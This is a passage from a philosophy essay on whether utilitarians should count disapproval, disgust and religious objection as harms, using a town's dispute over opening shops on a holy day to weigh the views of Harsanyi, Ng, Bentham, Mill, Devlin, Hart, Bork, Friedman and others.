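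This doesn't help Carla. With two options, the gap between them is again the same size for everyone, so someone with a slight preference counts as much as someone in agony. With more options, the result can depend on how we list them.

Suppose a town can afford a pool, a theatre or a car park. Ann wants only the pool and Ben wants only the theatre, so Ann's utilities are 1, 0, 0 and Ben's are 0, 1, 0. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the pool and the theatre tie when each person's utilities are divided by their standard deviation. An architect then offers a second theatre design, which Ben likes exactly as much as the first. Ann's utilities are now 1, 0, 0, 0 and Ben's are 0, 1, 1, 0. Ann's standard deviation falls to about 0.43, while Ben's rises to 0.5. After scaling, the pool is worth about 2.3 to Ann and either theatre is worth 2 to Ben. The second design has therefore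 broken the tie in favour of the pool, although neither Ann's nor Ben's preferences among the original options have changed.

### Counting noticeable differences

The last method uses Edgeworth's unit of pleasure, the smallest increase a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also associate it with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. We count how many of these steps there are between no pleasure and the pleasure a person feels, and treat every step as equal for everyone.

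Suppose we warm a cold room from 14°C to 20°C. One person feels a little better with every half degree, which makes 12 steps. Another feels a difference only every two degrees, which makes 3. Counting steps therefore gives the first person's comfort four times the weight. If they really enjoy the warmth four times as much, a utilitarian should accept this. But the second person may reach the same comfort in fewer, larger steps. We can't find out which is true by counting, because the method assumes that all the steps are equal.

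This method at least doesn't treat Carla and Dan alike, since relief from agony presumably involves far more noticeable steps than getting a softer chair. But like a hedonimeter, it leaves out any disapproval that the objectors don't feel. Anyone who wants to count that disapproval has to explain how getting their way can be good for the objectors when it doesn't change how they feel, or why their disapproval should count even if getting their way isn't good for them.

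## Which of a person's preferences bear on that person's own good?

Desire theorists can explain how an unfelt loss could be bad for the objectors, because they think getting what you want is good for you in itself. The philosopher Chris Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version of the theory, it is good for you even if you don't know you have it and feel nothing.

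The theory is attractive because it's hard to believe that we could benefit people by giving them things they don't care about and never will. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi called the underlying principle "preference autonomy". He wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

Few people accept without restrictions that getting what we want is good for us. We want some things by mistake, and others have little to do with our own lives. Philosophers have tried to exclude both kinds of preference without judging whether the preferences are decent, by asking what people would want if they had correct information and by limiting which preferences count towards a person's own good.

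### Correcting the facts

In the same essay, Harsanyi distinguished "manifest" preferences from "true" ones. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, including those that result from mistakes or strong emotions. True preferences are the informed preferences a person would have in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi later called these preferences "informed" because their definition depends on information, and he called actual preferences that conflict with them "mistaken".

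These corrections are meant to leave people's values unchanged. Harsanyi imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. We can say he chose wrongly if he misjudged his abilities or how long his interest will last. But if Peter has no wish to choose by intrinsic value, then even if mathematics is intrinsically more valuable than history, that isn't a reason to say he chose wrongly.

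It can be hard to say what an informed person would want. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that learning to appreciate it could take training. Giving him caviar now would satisfy a preference he would have if he were better informed, but it wouldn't benefit him. Harsanyi replied that Griffin had described the preference too loosely, because an informed Griffin would want to eat caviar only with a trained palate. Similarly, someone who objects to shops opening might come to like it after ten years in a town with open shops, but this doesn't show that opening them would be good for that person now.

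Other philosophers ask what the informed Griffin would want for his uninformed self. Heathwood notes that the informed self might despise the uninformed one and wish him ill. We could require the informed self to want only what is good for the uninformed one, but then we would be defining a person's good in terms of itself.

Richard Brandt proposed a test, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", for whether a desire is rational. Over some period, you repeatedly and vividly imagine the likely consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. If the desire survives, it is rational. Harsanyi objected that a drug addict might do this, conclude that life would be much better without the drug, and still crave it. Brandt's test would then count the craving as rational. Harsanyi thought the addict's own considered judgement should decide, and that the addict would have good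 reason to try medication or hypnosis next.

Harsanyi seems right about this, and his disagreement with Brandt also affects whether disgust counts. An objector might decide on reflection that trading does no harm but still feel revulsion at the sight of an open shop. The revulsion would count under Brandt's test if it survived the procedure, but not under Harsanyi's if the objector sincerely preferred to be rid of it.

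### How much disapproval would survive?

Suppose half of the seventy object because they falsely believe that shop assistants will have to work against their will and that nobody will come to worship. When these thirty-five people learn the facts, they lose their distress and their disapproval but still dislike the noise. The total becomes 75 − 35 − 17.5 − 35 = −12.5, so the shops stay closed, but by a much smaller margin.

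The other thirty-five are harder. Some believe that God has forbidden trading on the holy day. Harsanyi admitted that anyone who works out another person's informed preferences has to rely on their own best information. A council of atheists would therefore treat this belief as an error and discount the objection. A devout council would think the traders were misinformed and wouldn't want to open if they knew what God had commanded. The council could avoid taking sides by correcting only mistakes that believers and atheists alike would recognise, but then the religious objection stays in the sum.

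Other objectors may have no false beliefs and simply think that a community ought to keep one day free of commerce. Harsanyi accepted that fully informed people would still differ, because temperament, experience and social influences shape their attitudes. Heathwood doubts that full information would always remove even malicious desires. Philosophers who expect it to may be assuming that an informed person wants only things that are good to get. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, adds that different ways of idealising preferences may give significantly different results.

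Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, which aren't really the person's own, such as those of people who wash their hands compulsively or who convince themselves that they have fashionable tastes. An objector who disapproves only because disapproval seems respectable might belong in the second group. Harsanyi thought that the more pointless behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. But this rule would be risky to apply to religion, since many observances look pointless to outsiders.

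### Learning to want less

Some preferences are suspect because they are too easy to satisfy. Sen and Williams point out that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or the experience to want freedom. They may eventually get everything they want, but their situation still seems unfortunate. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. In the town, some residents may have stopped thinking about shopping on the holy day because the shops have always been shut. Any benefit they would get if the shops opened is missing from the 75 units.

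Harsanyi suggests that when most people who know about a benefit value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if they were better informed, unless they have a particular difficulty in enjoying it. But people can know all about a freer life and still not want it, because their upbringing has shaped their attitudes as well as their beliefs. Since Harsanyi allows social influences to shape informed preferences, his definition gives us no reason to discount such preferences.

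David Sobel (1998) suggests in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that such preferences may not be fully autonomous. Second-class status, or a culture that treats someone as essentially a nurturer, may keep that person from seeing that they can make claims on their own behalf. This explains the problem better, but giving the person more facts may not fix it.

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy preferences either by changing the world or by changing the preferences. Changing the preferences is sometimes sensible. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might try to interest her in painting. But a hypothetical machine could delete all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and make them want whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, they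 would strongly want it to be even. Connecting everyone to this machine would maximise preference satisfaction, but most of us would be horrified.

Zinke doubts that preference utilitarians can justify the obvious response, which is to satisfy people's existing preferences first and change them only when that is impossible. The reasons for this rule seem to involve autonomy, and their theory values only satisfied preferences. The town, for example, could end its dispute by making the seventy love open shops or by making the thirty love closed ones, and a theory that counts only satisfaction gives it no reason to respect what either group wants now.

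### Wanting things for other people

Some well-founded preferences have little to do with the person who holds them, and better information won't remove them. In an example of Derek Parfit's, you meet a stranger who apparently has a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but you never meet again and don't find out. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit found implausible.

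The philosopher Mark Overvold argued that unrestricted desire theories also make self-sacrifice impossible. To sacrifice yourself, you have to act voluntarily, know what you are doing, and do something that isn't in your own best interest. But if you act voluntarily, you do what you most want to do. If you are also well informed, these theories imply that what you most want is best for you, so your act can't be a sacrifice.

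Overvold proposed that a desire counts towards a person's welfare only if its object couldn't be true at a given time unless the person existed then. If you want a stranger to recover from an illness, that desire wouldn't count, because the stranger could recover even if you no longer existed. If seventy people want others to keep their shops shut, their desire wouldn't count either, because the shops could stay shut after all seventy had died.

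An objector could try to get round this by wishing to live in a town that keeps its holy day, which does require the objector to exist. Overvold noticed a similar problem with the wish for a happy spouse, since you can't have a spouse without existing. He therefore added that your own involvement has to be the reason for the desire. Sobel suggests a rough test, which is to ask how much more you care about causing or witnessing something than about it happening at all. An objector who would be equally troubled by shops opening a thousand miles away probably fails.

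Even with this addition, Overvold's rule gives strange results. Sobel points out that keeping your own promises requires you to exist, but we usually think of it as a moral aim, not a selfish one. The rule also excludes too much. Some fans care as much about their team winning as about anything in their own lives, and Heathwood finds it implausible that a win does them no good just because the team could win without them.

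Excluding moral preferences instead wouldn't be enough, because some preferences are neither moral nor good for the person who has them. Sobel imagines developing a preference for maximising the welfare of everyone called David. This preference wouldn't be especially moral, and satisfying it wouldn't necessarily do Sobel any good.

Harsanyi doubted that we need a special rule. He called preferences "extraneous" if they concern things that don't significantly affect the person's own life, such as conditions in the distant future or remote parts of the universe. He thought sensible people would give these preferences so little priority that they would hardly affect anyone's utility, though he still excluded them from the social sum, along with all other external preferences. People may care little about remote parts of the universe, but they often care a lot about what their neighbours do.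 The seventy, for example, give their unfelt disapproval twice as much weight as the noise.

### Pizza, radios and dinosaurs

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) considers how people want things, as well as what they want. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again because you think it was right. In one sense you did what you most wanted, since you chose freely, but in another sense you wanted only the pizza.

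Heathwood thinks that only the second kind of desire, which he calls genuine attraction, bears on welfare. Giving up the slice was therefore a small but real sacrifice. His view also explains why a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees needn't benefit from doing so. Similarly, Lois hears people in a museum talking about being eaten by a dinosaur and thinks that she wouldn't like that either. She would choose avoiding it over almost anything else, but forming this desire and having it satisfied doesn't make her day any better.

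Heathwood doesn't exclude all moral desires. If you would really enjoy seeing your friend eat the pizza, giving it up might be good for you. In the town, an objector who coolly believes that people ought to oppose trading loses nothing when the shops open, but one who loves the idea of the whole town resting together does lose something. This seems more plausible than treating all seventy alike. But to apply it, the town would have to find out how many objectors are of each kind, which a vote or petition wouldn't show.

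Another way to deal with Parfit's stranger is to require awareness. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you are aware, at the same time, that you have the desire and that it is satisfied. You don't benefit from the stranger's recovery because you don't know about it. Some philosophers think people can be harmed without knowing it, for example by a spouse's affair. The awareness requirement makes little difference in the town, since the objectors know what they want and can see whether the shops are open.

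### Minding and concerning

The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, proposes a stricter filter, based on two ways other people's welfare can affect what we prefer. If you feel bad because people are suffering in Africa, their suffering lowers your welfare, which Ng calls "minding". Ng uses "concerning" for cases where you would help them even if doing so lowered your welfare overall, after taking all your feelings into account.

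Suppose the second of two people has the utility function

u₂ = w₂ + 0.5w₁

where w₁ and w₂ are the two people's welfare. Any happiness or sadness that the second person feels about the first is already part of w₂. The 0.5w₁ is concern, which affects what the second person chooses but not how well their own life goes.

Several economists told Ng that pure concern for others was impossible, because people who help others must be happier for having helped. Ng replied with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion units and sends everyone else somewhere nice. If you press neither, everyone goes to hell, including you. You will remember nothing afterwards, so you can't feel guilty about pressing A or proud of pressing B. Ng thinks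 most people would press B. If so, they would be choosing less happiness for themselves purely for the sake of others. Unrestricted desire theories rule out this kind of self-sacrifice.

Ng thinks a utilitarian should count minding but not concern. To show why minding counts, Ng imagines two people drawing lots to decide which of them dies. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve. Most of us would hope that the second person survives, because the relatives' grief matters. Concern doesn't count because the sum already includes the other person's welfare in full, so adding the concern would count that welfare more than once. Ng also argues that only happiness is good in itself. Harsanyi had called a compulsive hand-washer's preference spurious. Ng points out that curing the compulsion would be good but taking away the water before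 the cure would be bad, and explains both judgements by how each act would affect happiness.

The objectors' unfelt disapproval isn't always concern in Ng's sense. It is if they want to save the traders from sin for the traders' own sake. If they simply think trading is wrong, Ng's scheme would class the preference as "irrational", a label that covers any departure from a person's own welfare that isn't due to ignorance or concern for others. This is a harsh word for acting on principle, but either way the disapproval drops out of the sum:

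| What the town counts | Shopping or trading | Noise | Distress | Unfelt disapproval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actual preferences | +75 | −35 | −35 | −70 | −65 |
| Preferences after correcting half the objectors | +75 | −35 | −17.5 | −35 | −12.5 |
| Effects on welfare only | +75 | −35 | −35 | 0 | +5 |
| Effects on welfare after the same correction | +75 | −35 | −17.5 | 0 | +22.5 |

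Counting only welfare favors opening the shops by a margin of 5, but small changes would reverse this result. If each objector felt 0.1 units more distress, the total would fall to −2. If six of them had the genuine attraction to a quiet holy day that Heathwood describes, and we counted their disapproval in full, it would fall to −1.

Ng's filter also doesn't remove the influence of moralistic preferences. Harsanyi observed that fans enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted it to win. The objectors likewise feel distress because they already disapprove. Ng would count this distress in principle, but accepts that in practice we may have to ignore many feelings about other people's affairs because counting them would be difficult or have bad side effects.

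### Would people agree to count only their welfare?

Filters like these leave out much of what people care about. Sobel argues that this creates a dilemma for utilitarians who define welfare by preferences. If they count everything a person wants as part of their welfare, self-sacrifice becomes impossible and considerate people lose out. If they don't, they have to explain why only some of the person's concerns should count.

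Sobel illustrates the first half of the dilemma with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if whatever she left would go to waste, but she thinks an equal split is fair. A compromise halfway between their stated preferences gives Iago three quarters. If Desdemona accepts this as fair and changes her preference to match, the next compromise gives Iago seven eighths, and so on until she has almost nothing.

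Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Someone might choose the forest without thinking it would be better for them. If we then promote only their welfare, we give no weight to their concern for the forest, however strong it is. Sobel compares this to a waiter who asks what you would order if you ignored your health, then brings you ice cream instead of the salad you ordered.

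Sobel would instead let informed people decide which of their concerns to put forward, knowing how these will be added to everyone else's. He calls this the "autonomy principle". Once Desdemona understood the procedure, she could put forward her appetite for cake instead of her view about fairness, and the compromise would be to split the cake equally. An environmentalist could put forward a concern for the rain forest.

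Sen had already objected to this kind of proposal. Sen argued that an idealist's willingness to sacrifice everything for a cause doesn't make it acceptable for others to ignore the idealist's welfare as long as the cause does well. Sobel concedes that basic needs, such as food, should perhaps always count, but thinks people should decide for themselves beyond that.

The autonomy principle doesn't settle the holy day dispute, because it lets people choose what to support but not how much weight they have. If each objector's weight depends on everything they care about, the total goes back to −65. If it depends on their loss of welfare, each objector has one unit of weight. They could use that unit to support the holy day instead of their own peace and quiet, but the total would still be +5.

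Sobel is right that counting only people's welfare isn't the same as respecting what they want. The argument has less force against a council that aims to make residents' lives go better, since that aim doesn't require promoting everything they care about. Such a council could leave the rain forest out of its estimate of an environmentalist's welfare and still protect the forest for other reasons.

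### Preferences and bargains

The economist Robin Hanson defends counting people's preferences even when they never experience their satisfaction, but for a different purpose. In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he describes economic efficiency as a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want. People who give money to Africa want it to help real Africans, not just to feel that it has. A tool that ignored this preference would miss deals that donors would gladly make.

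Suppose each unit in the holy day example is worth £10 to each resident, and the traders are free to open. Each of the thirty gains £25 from opening, so it would take more than £750 to persuade them all to accept closure. To avoid the noise and distress alone, the seventy objectors would pay at most £10 each, and the resulting £700 isn't enough. But they also care about the holy day itself, and would pay up to £20 each to protect it. If they each pay £12, they raise £840, which gives each of the thirty £28 for accepting closure. Everyone prefers this to having the shops open, but a council that looked only at welfare would think no deal was possible.

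Hanson would count racists' preferences too, along with other people's offence at racists getting their way, and expects that enough of this offence would prevent racists from getting much of what they want. This is weak protection for a small or poor minority, who may have little to bargain with. But Hanson doesn't claim that efficient deals are moral, and expects them not to be when many of the people involved don't want to be moral. The £12 shows that the objectors would give something up to keep the holy day, but not that keeping it would make their own lives go better, just as a donation to Africa doesn't show that the donor expects to benefit.

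## Should disgust, tradition or religious objection count as a harm?

A council that counted only effects on welfare would ignore disapproval that caused the objectors no distress, but it would still count the distress they felt. That distress lowers their welfare as much as the noise does, so if the noise is a reason to close the shops, it isn't obvious why the distress isn't one too. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, mostly over sex and religion, where disgust is often strong and the penalties used to be severe.

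### Bentham on antipathy

In *Offences Against One's Self*, written around 1785, Bentham examined the harms blamed on sex between men, which English law then punished with death, and found little evidence for any of them. To the objection that such sex produced no children, he replied that if men deserved burning for that, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He also noted that English lawmakers had made it a capital crime when the only penalty for fraud or malicious destruction of property was compensation. He suspected them of acting on antipathy, because lawmakers worried about harm would have started with the obvious harms.

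Bentham thought people slide easily from physical disgust to moral condemnation, and then to wanting someone punished. He shared the disgust and called the taste "preposterous". But he wrote that if another man loves carrion, that is nothing to me as long as I can eat fresh meat. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he called judging acts by one's own feelings about them the "principle of sympathy and antipathy", and listed it as a rival to the principle of utility because the two only sometimes agree.

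This explains why disgust is poor evidence that an act does harm. But disgust is also unpleasant, and Bentham admitted that people who feel antipathy suffer whenever they think of its object. He wrote that this pain "unquestionably" counts towards the mischief of the act. He even counted the pleasure they would get from seeing the offender suffer as a further reason to punish, though he then gave several reasons against punishing.

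One response is that the antipathy rests on prejudice, so argument might cure it. Suppose 10,000 people each suffer one unit of distress at the thought that a certain man is free. Prison would end their distress but make him 6,000 units worse off, so total utility would be higher if he were imprisoned. If argument could halve everyone's distress with little loss of utility, leaving him free would cause only 5,000 units of distress, and he should stay free. If it removed only a third of the distress, total utility would again be higher with him in prison.

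Bentham also argued that if antipathy justified punishment, "one should never know where to stop". A king could punish anyone he disliked, and so could a majority. Protestants who burned men for sodomy couldn't consistently condemn the Spaniards for burning Moors. This isn't quite right, because a utilitarian would stop when the punishment does more harm than it prevents. But kings and majorities are unlikely to weigh those harms honestly when they hate the person, so it is sensible not to leave the judgment to them. Bentham added that being hated is already a heavy punishment, and that it gets heavier as more people join in.

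In the town, Bentham would presumably count the distress, which gives a total of +5, and then try to talk the objectors out of some of it. This protects the traders only as long as the total stays positive.

### Mill and the thief

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. He knew that many people feel injured by conduct they find distasteful. A religious bigot accused of ignoring other people's feelings, he wrote, may reply that they ignore his by keeping up their abominable worship. Mill answered that there is "no parity" between my feeling for my own opinion and your offence at my holding it, any more than between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it.

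Mill's test case was a country whose Muslim majority wants to ban pork. They find it revolting and sincerely believe that God forbids it. The ban wouldn't be religious persecution, since no religion makes it a duty to eat pork. Mill concluded that the only good objection to the ban is that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes.

Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, points out that Mill admits private conduct can affect people who dislike it, but never accepts their dislike, disgust or moral disapproval as a reason to interfere. This position is hard to defend because Mill also regarded utility as the final test of every ethical question, and a consistent utilitarian has to count every effect. Some scholars reply that Mill didn't regard private conduct as a moral matter. Ten answers that this makes no difference, because utilitarians should apply sanctions whenever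 doing so increases happiness, whether or not the conduct is immoral.

The comparison with the thief doesn't help Mill much either. The thief's desire for the purse may be as strong as the owner's, and a utilitarian has to count both. We side with the owner because everyone is better off when people can rely on keeping what they own. Mill needs a similar argument about opinions and diets, and he argues that majorities who interfere in other people's private lives usually misjudge what is good for those people or don't consider it. This is a good reason not to ban pork for the sake of the people who eat it, but it is less relevant to a ban meant to protect people who find it disgusting, since they aren't mistaken about being disgusted.

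A utilitarian could still adopt a rule of leaving private conduct alone, because majorities almost always give their own disgust too much weight. Mill's examples of Spanish Catholics and New England Puritans support that claim. But the rule is then only as well supported as the claim, and Mill seems to have wanted a firmer basis for liberty. Ten concludes that Mill's defence of liberty isn't purely utilitarian.

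Running a shop isn't purely private conduct, and Mill discussed Sunday laws separately. He thought it might be right for the law to suspend most business one day a week, because some people's work can force others to work too. But he opposed banning Sunday amusements, or banning anything merely because it is a sin. On this view, the council should count the noise and any loss of rest, but not the distress. With the town's figures, opening the shops would yield 75 − 35 = +40.

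### Devlin, Hart and the jury

In 1957 the Wolfenden Committee, appointed by the British government, recommended by 12 votes to 1 that sex between consenting men in private should stop being a crime. It said there must be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that no such realm exists.

*Legislating Morality* (Bassham, 2012) reconstructs Devlin's argument that a society needs some shared moral principles to hold together and may protect whatever it needs to survive. Devlin concludes that it can use the law against immorality, as it does against treason, even when a particular act does no damage. One man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but if half the population did it, society would suffer. Devlin also thought that most people accept their moral beliefs as a whole, usually from their religion,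 so an attack on one belief can weaken the rest.

Devlin treated disgust as a sign that an act is near the limit of what a society can tolerate, rather than as a cost to add to the others, and only if the disgust is deeply felt and "not manufactured". He didn't think a majority's dislike was enough. For the law's purposes, he counted an act as immoral only if twelve people picked at random could be expected to agree, after discussion, that it is. This test would make it hard to close the town's shops. Twelve residents picked at random from the hundred would all be objectors only about once in a hundred times, and on average three or four of them would want the shops open.

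The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart became Devlin's most persistent critic. In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), he distinguished the morality that a society actually accepts from the principles we use to criticise it. If most people approve of enforcing their society's morality, this doesn't show that they are right to. Hart also doubted that every society is entitled to preserve itself. It might be better for a society devoted mainly to persecuting a minority to fall apart. A utilitarian would agree, since utilitarians value a society's survival only for its effects on people and animals.

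Hart's best-known objection was that Devlin had no evidence. Several European countries had stopped punishing gay sex long before, despite strong public disapproval, and hadn't disintegrated. Devlin sometimes wrote as if a society were its shared moral ideas. On that view, any change in those ideas would end one society and begin another, which is no reason to prevent the change. Devlin later explained that he meant only that breaches of shared morality can threaten a society, so lawmakers shouldn't decide in advance never to act against them. Bassham accepts this as a clarification but still thinks Hart wins the point, because Devlin never shows that the threat is serious, as he must at some stage.

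Parliament followed the committee's advice for England and Wales in 1967, and society survived there too. This is weaker evidence than the European cases. Devlin had always said that the limits of tolerance shift, so he could have replied that the public had become more tolerant by then.

In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Joel Feinberg expects most modern readers to give up on Devlin's claims about social disintegration, but thinks Devlin argues better when he attacks Hart's views. Devlin pointed out that a murderer can't plead that the victim consented, which is hard to explain if the law exists only to stop people from harming others against their will. Hart replied that such a rule may protect people from themselves, which is a reasonable answer but gives up part of Mill's principle.

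Hart also considered a more modest version of Devlin's case, which he called the conservative thesis: a majority may use the law to protect a moral environment it values, whether or not society would collapse without it. This fits the holy day well, because one open shop hardly matters, but if they all open, the town no longer has a day when everything stops. According to Bassham, someone who defends a law on these grounds has to show that the tradition is valuable, that the conduct threatens it, and that protecting it is worth the loss of freedom and the cost of enforcement.

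Bassham prefers to reply that individual rights can require a society to accept such risks. A majority can't restrict my religion just because my worship might subtly change the atmosphere. Utilitarians must first show that respecting the right does more good before they can give this reply. They have to compare what the objectors would lose if the tradition were lost with what the traders would lose without the freedom, and the conservative thesis adds a loss to that comparison.

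### Contraception and smoke

In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law against using contraceptives because it invaded the privacy of married couples. Robert Bork, then a law professor, attacked the decision in "Neutral Principles and Some First Amendment Problems" (1971). He compared it with an imaginary case in which an electricity company asks a court to strike down a limit on smoke. In both cases, he argued, one group wants to do something that another group wants to stop. The couples would get gratification from using contraceptives, and supporters of the ban get it from living where contraceptives are forbidden. The company would gain from cheaper electricity, and its neighbours gain from cleaner air. Bork thought judges had no neutral way to rank one group's gratifications above another's, so they should let the majority decide both cases unless the Constitution had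 already made the choice.

Bork aimed this argument at judges and thought legislatures were free to make such choices. A town council may therefore close the shops or open them, but it can't use his argument to decide which it should do.

David Friedman, in *Landsburg v Bork*, restates the argument in a way that applies to everyone. Pollution is an injury only because people mind it. A factory that changed the mix of harmless gases in the air in a way that mattered to nobody would injure nobody. In economics, harming someone means lowering their utility. So if knowing that I read pornography or work on Sundays lowers your utility, I am harming you, and there seems to be as much reason in principle for the law to stop me as to stop pollution. Friedman, a libertarian, found the argument persuasive even though he disagreed with its conclusion.

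The argument puts the two harms in the same category, but they may differ greatly in size. An unwanted pregnancy can change a couple's whole life, while the thought of other people using contraceptives rarely changes anyone's. Someone who is willing to compare utilities between people can therefore oppose the ban on contraception and support the limit on smoke. Bork denied that judges have a neutral scale for such comparisons, much as Robbins denied that economists have one. But if nobody has one, legislators who limit smoke have no better reason than legislators who ban contraception, only enough votes to pass the law.

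### Distant pornography and distant drilling

In *Censorship, Environmentalism and Steubenville*, published on The Big Questions in March 2013, the economist Steven Landsburg compared two imaginary people. Farnsworth McCrankypants is deeply distressed by the idea that someone, somewhere, might be looking at pornography. Granola McMustardseed is just as distressed by the idea that someone might be drilling for oil in a wilderness she never plans to visit. Landsburg felt strongly that Farnsworth's distress shouldn't affect public policy, and he could see no relevant difference between Farnsworth and Granola.

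People who find Farnsworth ridiculous often sympathise with Granola. They may think that drilling is bad for wildlife or for future visitors, but those are separate harms, and we can count them without counting her distress. If we count the distress itself, Landsburg is right that Farnsworth has an equal claim. (Economists do sometimes put a value on preferences like Granola's.)

A third case, about an assault that the victim didn't notice, caused an outcry. Landsburg then explained in The Big Questions' *Blog Notes* that he had been looking for a rule about what should be legal. "Do anything that doesn't hurt anybody" forbids too much, since driving on the Sabbath or reading Karl Marx can upset someone. The alternative, "Do anything that causes no direct physical harm", would allow serious violations of people who are unaware of them. He admitted he had no better rule.

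### The uninvited guest

In *Response to Bork and Landsburg*, Friedman replaced the assault with a milder example. You go away for a few months, and a stranger whose hobby is picking locks moves into your house. The stranger tidies up before you return and leaves everything as it was, so you find out only because a hidden camera recorded the visit. Like Farnsworth, you have lost only your peace of mind. Friedman thinks the stranger's visit should be illegal but reading pornography shouldn't be.

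His explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of legal rule. Under a property rule, people need the owner's permission to use something. Under a liability rule, they may harm someone without asking, but they have to pay compensation afterwards. The law applies a property rule to driving someone else's car. It applies a liability rule to denting that car, because drivers can't ask everyone else on the road for permission to put them at risk.

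A property rule works well for houses. If the stranger values a stay in your house more than you mind having a guest, they can offer you rent, and the price you accept will reflect how you feel about strangers seeing your secrets. Under a liability rule, you would first have to find out who had been there, then persuade a court to put a figure on your distress.

With pornography, giving the right to either the reader or the objectors will sometimes produce the wrong result. Suppose a man would give up a magazine for £5, and a thousand people would each pay a penny to stop him reading it. Together they could offer him £10, but collecting the pennies would cost more than that. If they had the right to forbid it instead, a man who valued the magazine at £20 would have to track them all down and buy their permission. Friedman would give the right to the reader, because enforcing a ban requires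 an expensive and intrusive apparatus. He rejects a liability rule because a court can check the cost of repairing a car, but not a person's claim to suffer from someone else's reading or from drilling in a distant wilderness.

So for Friedman, the owner's distress and Farnsworth's are the same kind of harm, but they differ in how easily we can measure them and take them into account. This explains well why the law treats the cases differently, but it protects the reader only as long as we lack the technology to measure distress. With a cheap and accurate hedonimeter, a court could measure Farnsworth's distress and make the reader pay for it. Friedman's argument is also weaker for shops than for magazines. Anyone can see whether a shop is open, so officials can enforce a closing law without searches, and a hundred neighbours might be able to reach a bargain.

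### Physical effects, property, consent and sincerity

Others have tried to draw the line by the nature of the act or the harm, for example by counting only physical effects. This rule doesn't assume in advance which side is right, but it gives odd results. Landsburg points out that a neighbour's porch light sends trillions of photons into your body, and the law ignores them. The uninvited guest also had a physical effect, by walking around your house, but did no damage. We would probably explain the difference by saying that people mind the footsteps and not the photons, but then we are counting what people mind, as Bork did.

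Property seems to fit the cases better. The house belongs to you, and the reader's computer doesn't belong to Farnsworth. Landsburg replied that this solves nothing, because the dispute is about who should control what happens on the computer. He is right that appealing to property assumes the answer, unless we have some other reason to give one side the right. Friedman's reason is the cost of enforcement. Marginal Revolution's *Psychic Harm, Repugnant Conclusions and Presumed Consent* instead recommends ignoring psychic harms as far as possible, using ethics to decide who owns what, and then letting people trade. People would own their bodies, for example, because autonomy is valuable. This position is coherent, but it uses ethics to decide most of the question before anyone measures utility.

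The same Marginal Revolution post gives an example from real policy. Many European countries presume that people consented to donate their organs after death unless they opted out. This saves lives, but some people regard taking organs from the dead as desecration. The post suggests that their distress would probably fade quickly if money were on offer. That might be true of mild unease, but people with a serious religious objection might find the offer insulting and become more distressed.

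Consent has the same weakness as property. The guest entered your house without your consent, but the reader also opened the magazine without Farnsworth's consent. To say that the guest needed permission and the reader didn't, we must already know who has the right to decide.

Testing whether distress is sincere assumes nothing about rights, because sincerity is a question of fact. As Landsburg notes, we have only Farnsworth's word for how much he suffers, and rewarding distress may encourage people to cultivate it. But the test excludes only pretended distress. Mill accepted that the Muslims in his example really were revolted by pork, and objectors who would each pay £12 to protect their holy day are probably not pretending either.

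The clearest difference between the homeowner and Farnsworth is that the homeowner's preference is about their own home, while Farnsworth's is about a stranger's reading. Dworkin calls the first kind of preference personal and the second external. The distinction needs its own defence, which Dworkin gave by arguing that counting external preferences counts some people twice.

### Sunstein on private prejudice

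In "Naked Preferences and the Constitution" (1984), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that several clauses of the US Constitution forbid the government to favour one group over another merely because the favoured group wanted the advantage and had the political power to get it. Under these clauses, the government has to be able to point to some public value that the law serves.

Prejudice is the clearest example of a preference that can't justify a law by itself. *Palmore v. Sidoti*, also from 1984, involved a divorced white couple in Florida. After the mother married a black man, a state court gave the father custody of their young daughter because it expected other people's hostility to the marriage to harm her. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices accepted that such private biases were real and might affect the girl, but wrote that the law "cannot, directly or indirectly,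 give them effect".

This goes further than ignoring Farnsworth, because the girl had no prejudice of her own and any utilitarian would count the harm to her. A utilitarian could still defend the ruling, since the opposite decision would make parents afraid to marry someone of another race in case they lost their children, and would give prejudiced people more power over everyone else. But the justices relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and they would presumably have reached the same decision even if it had been much worse for the girl.

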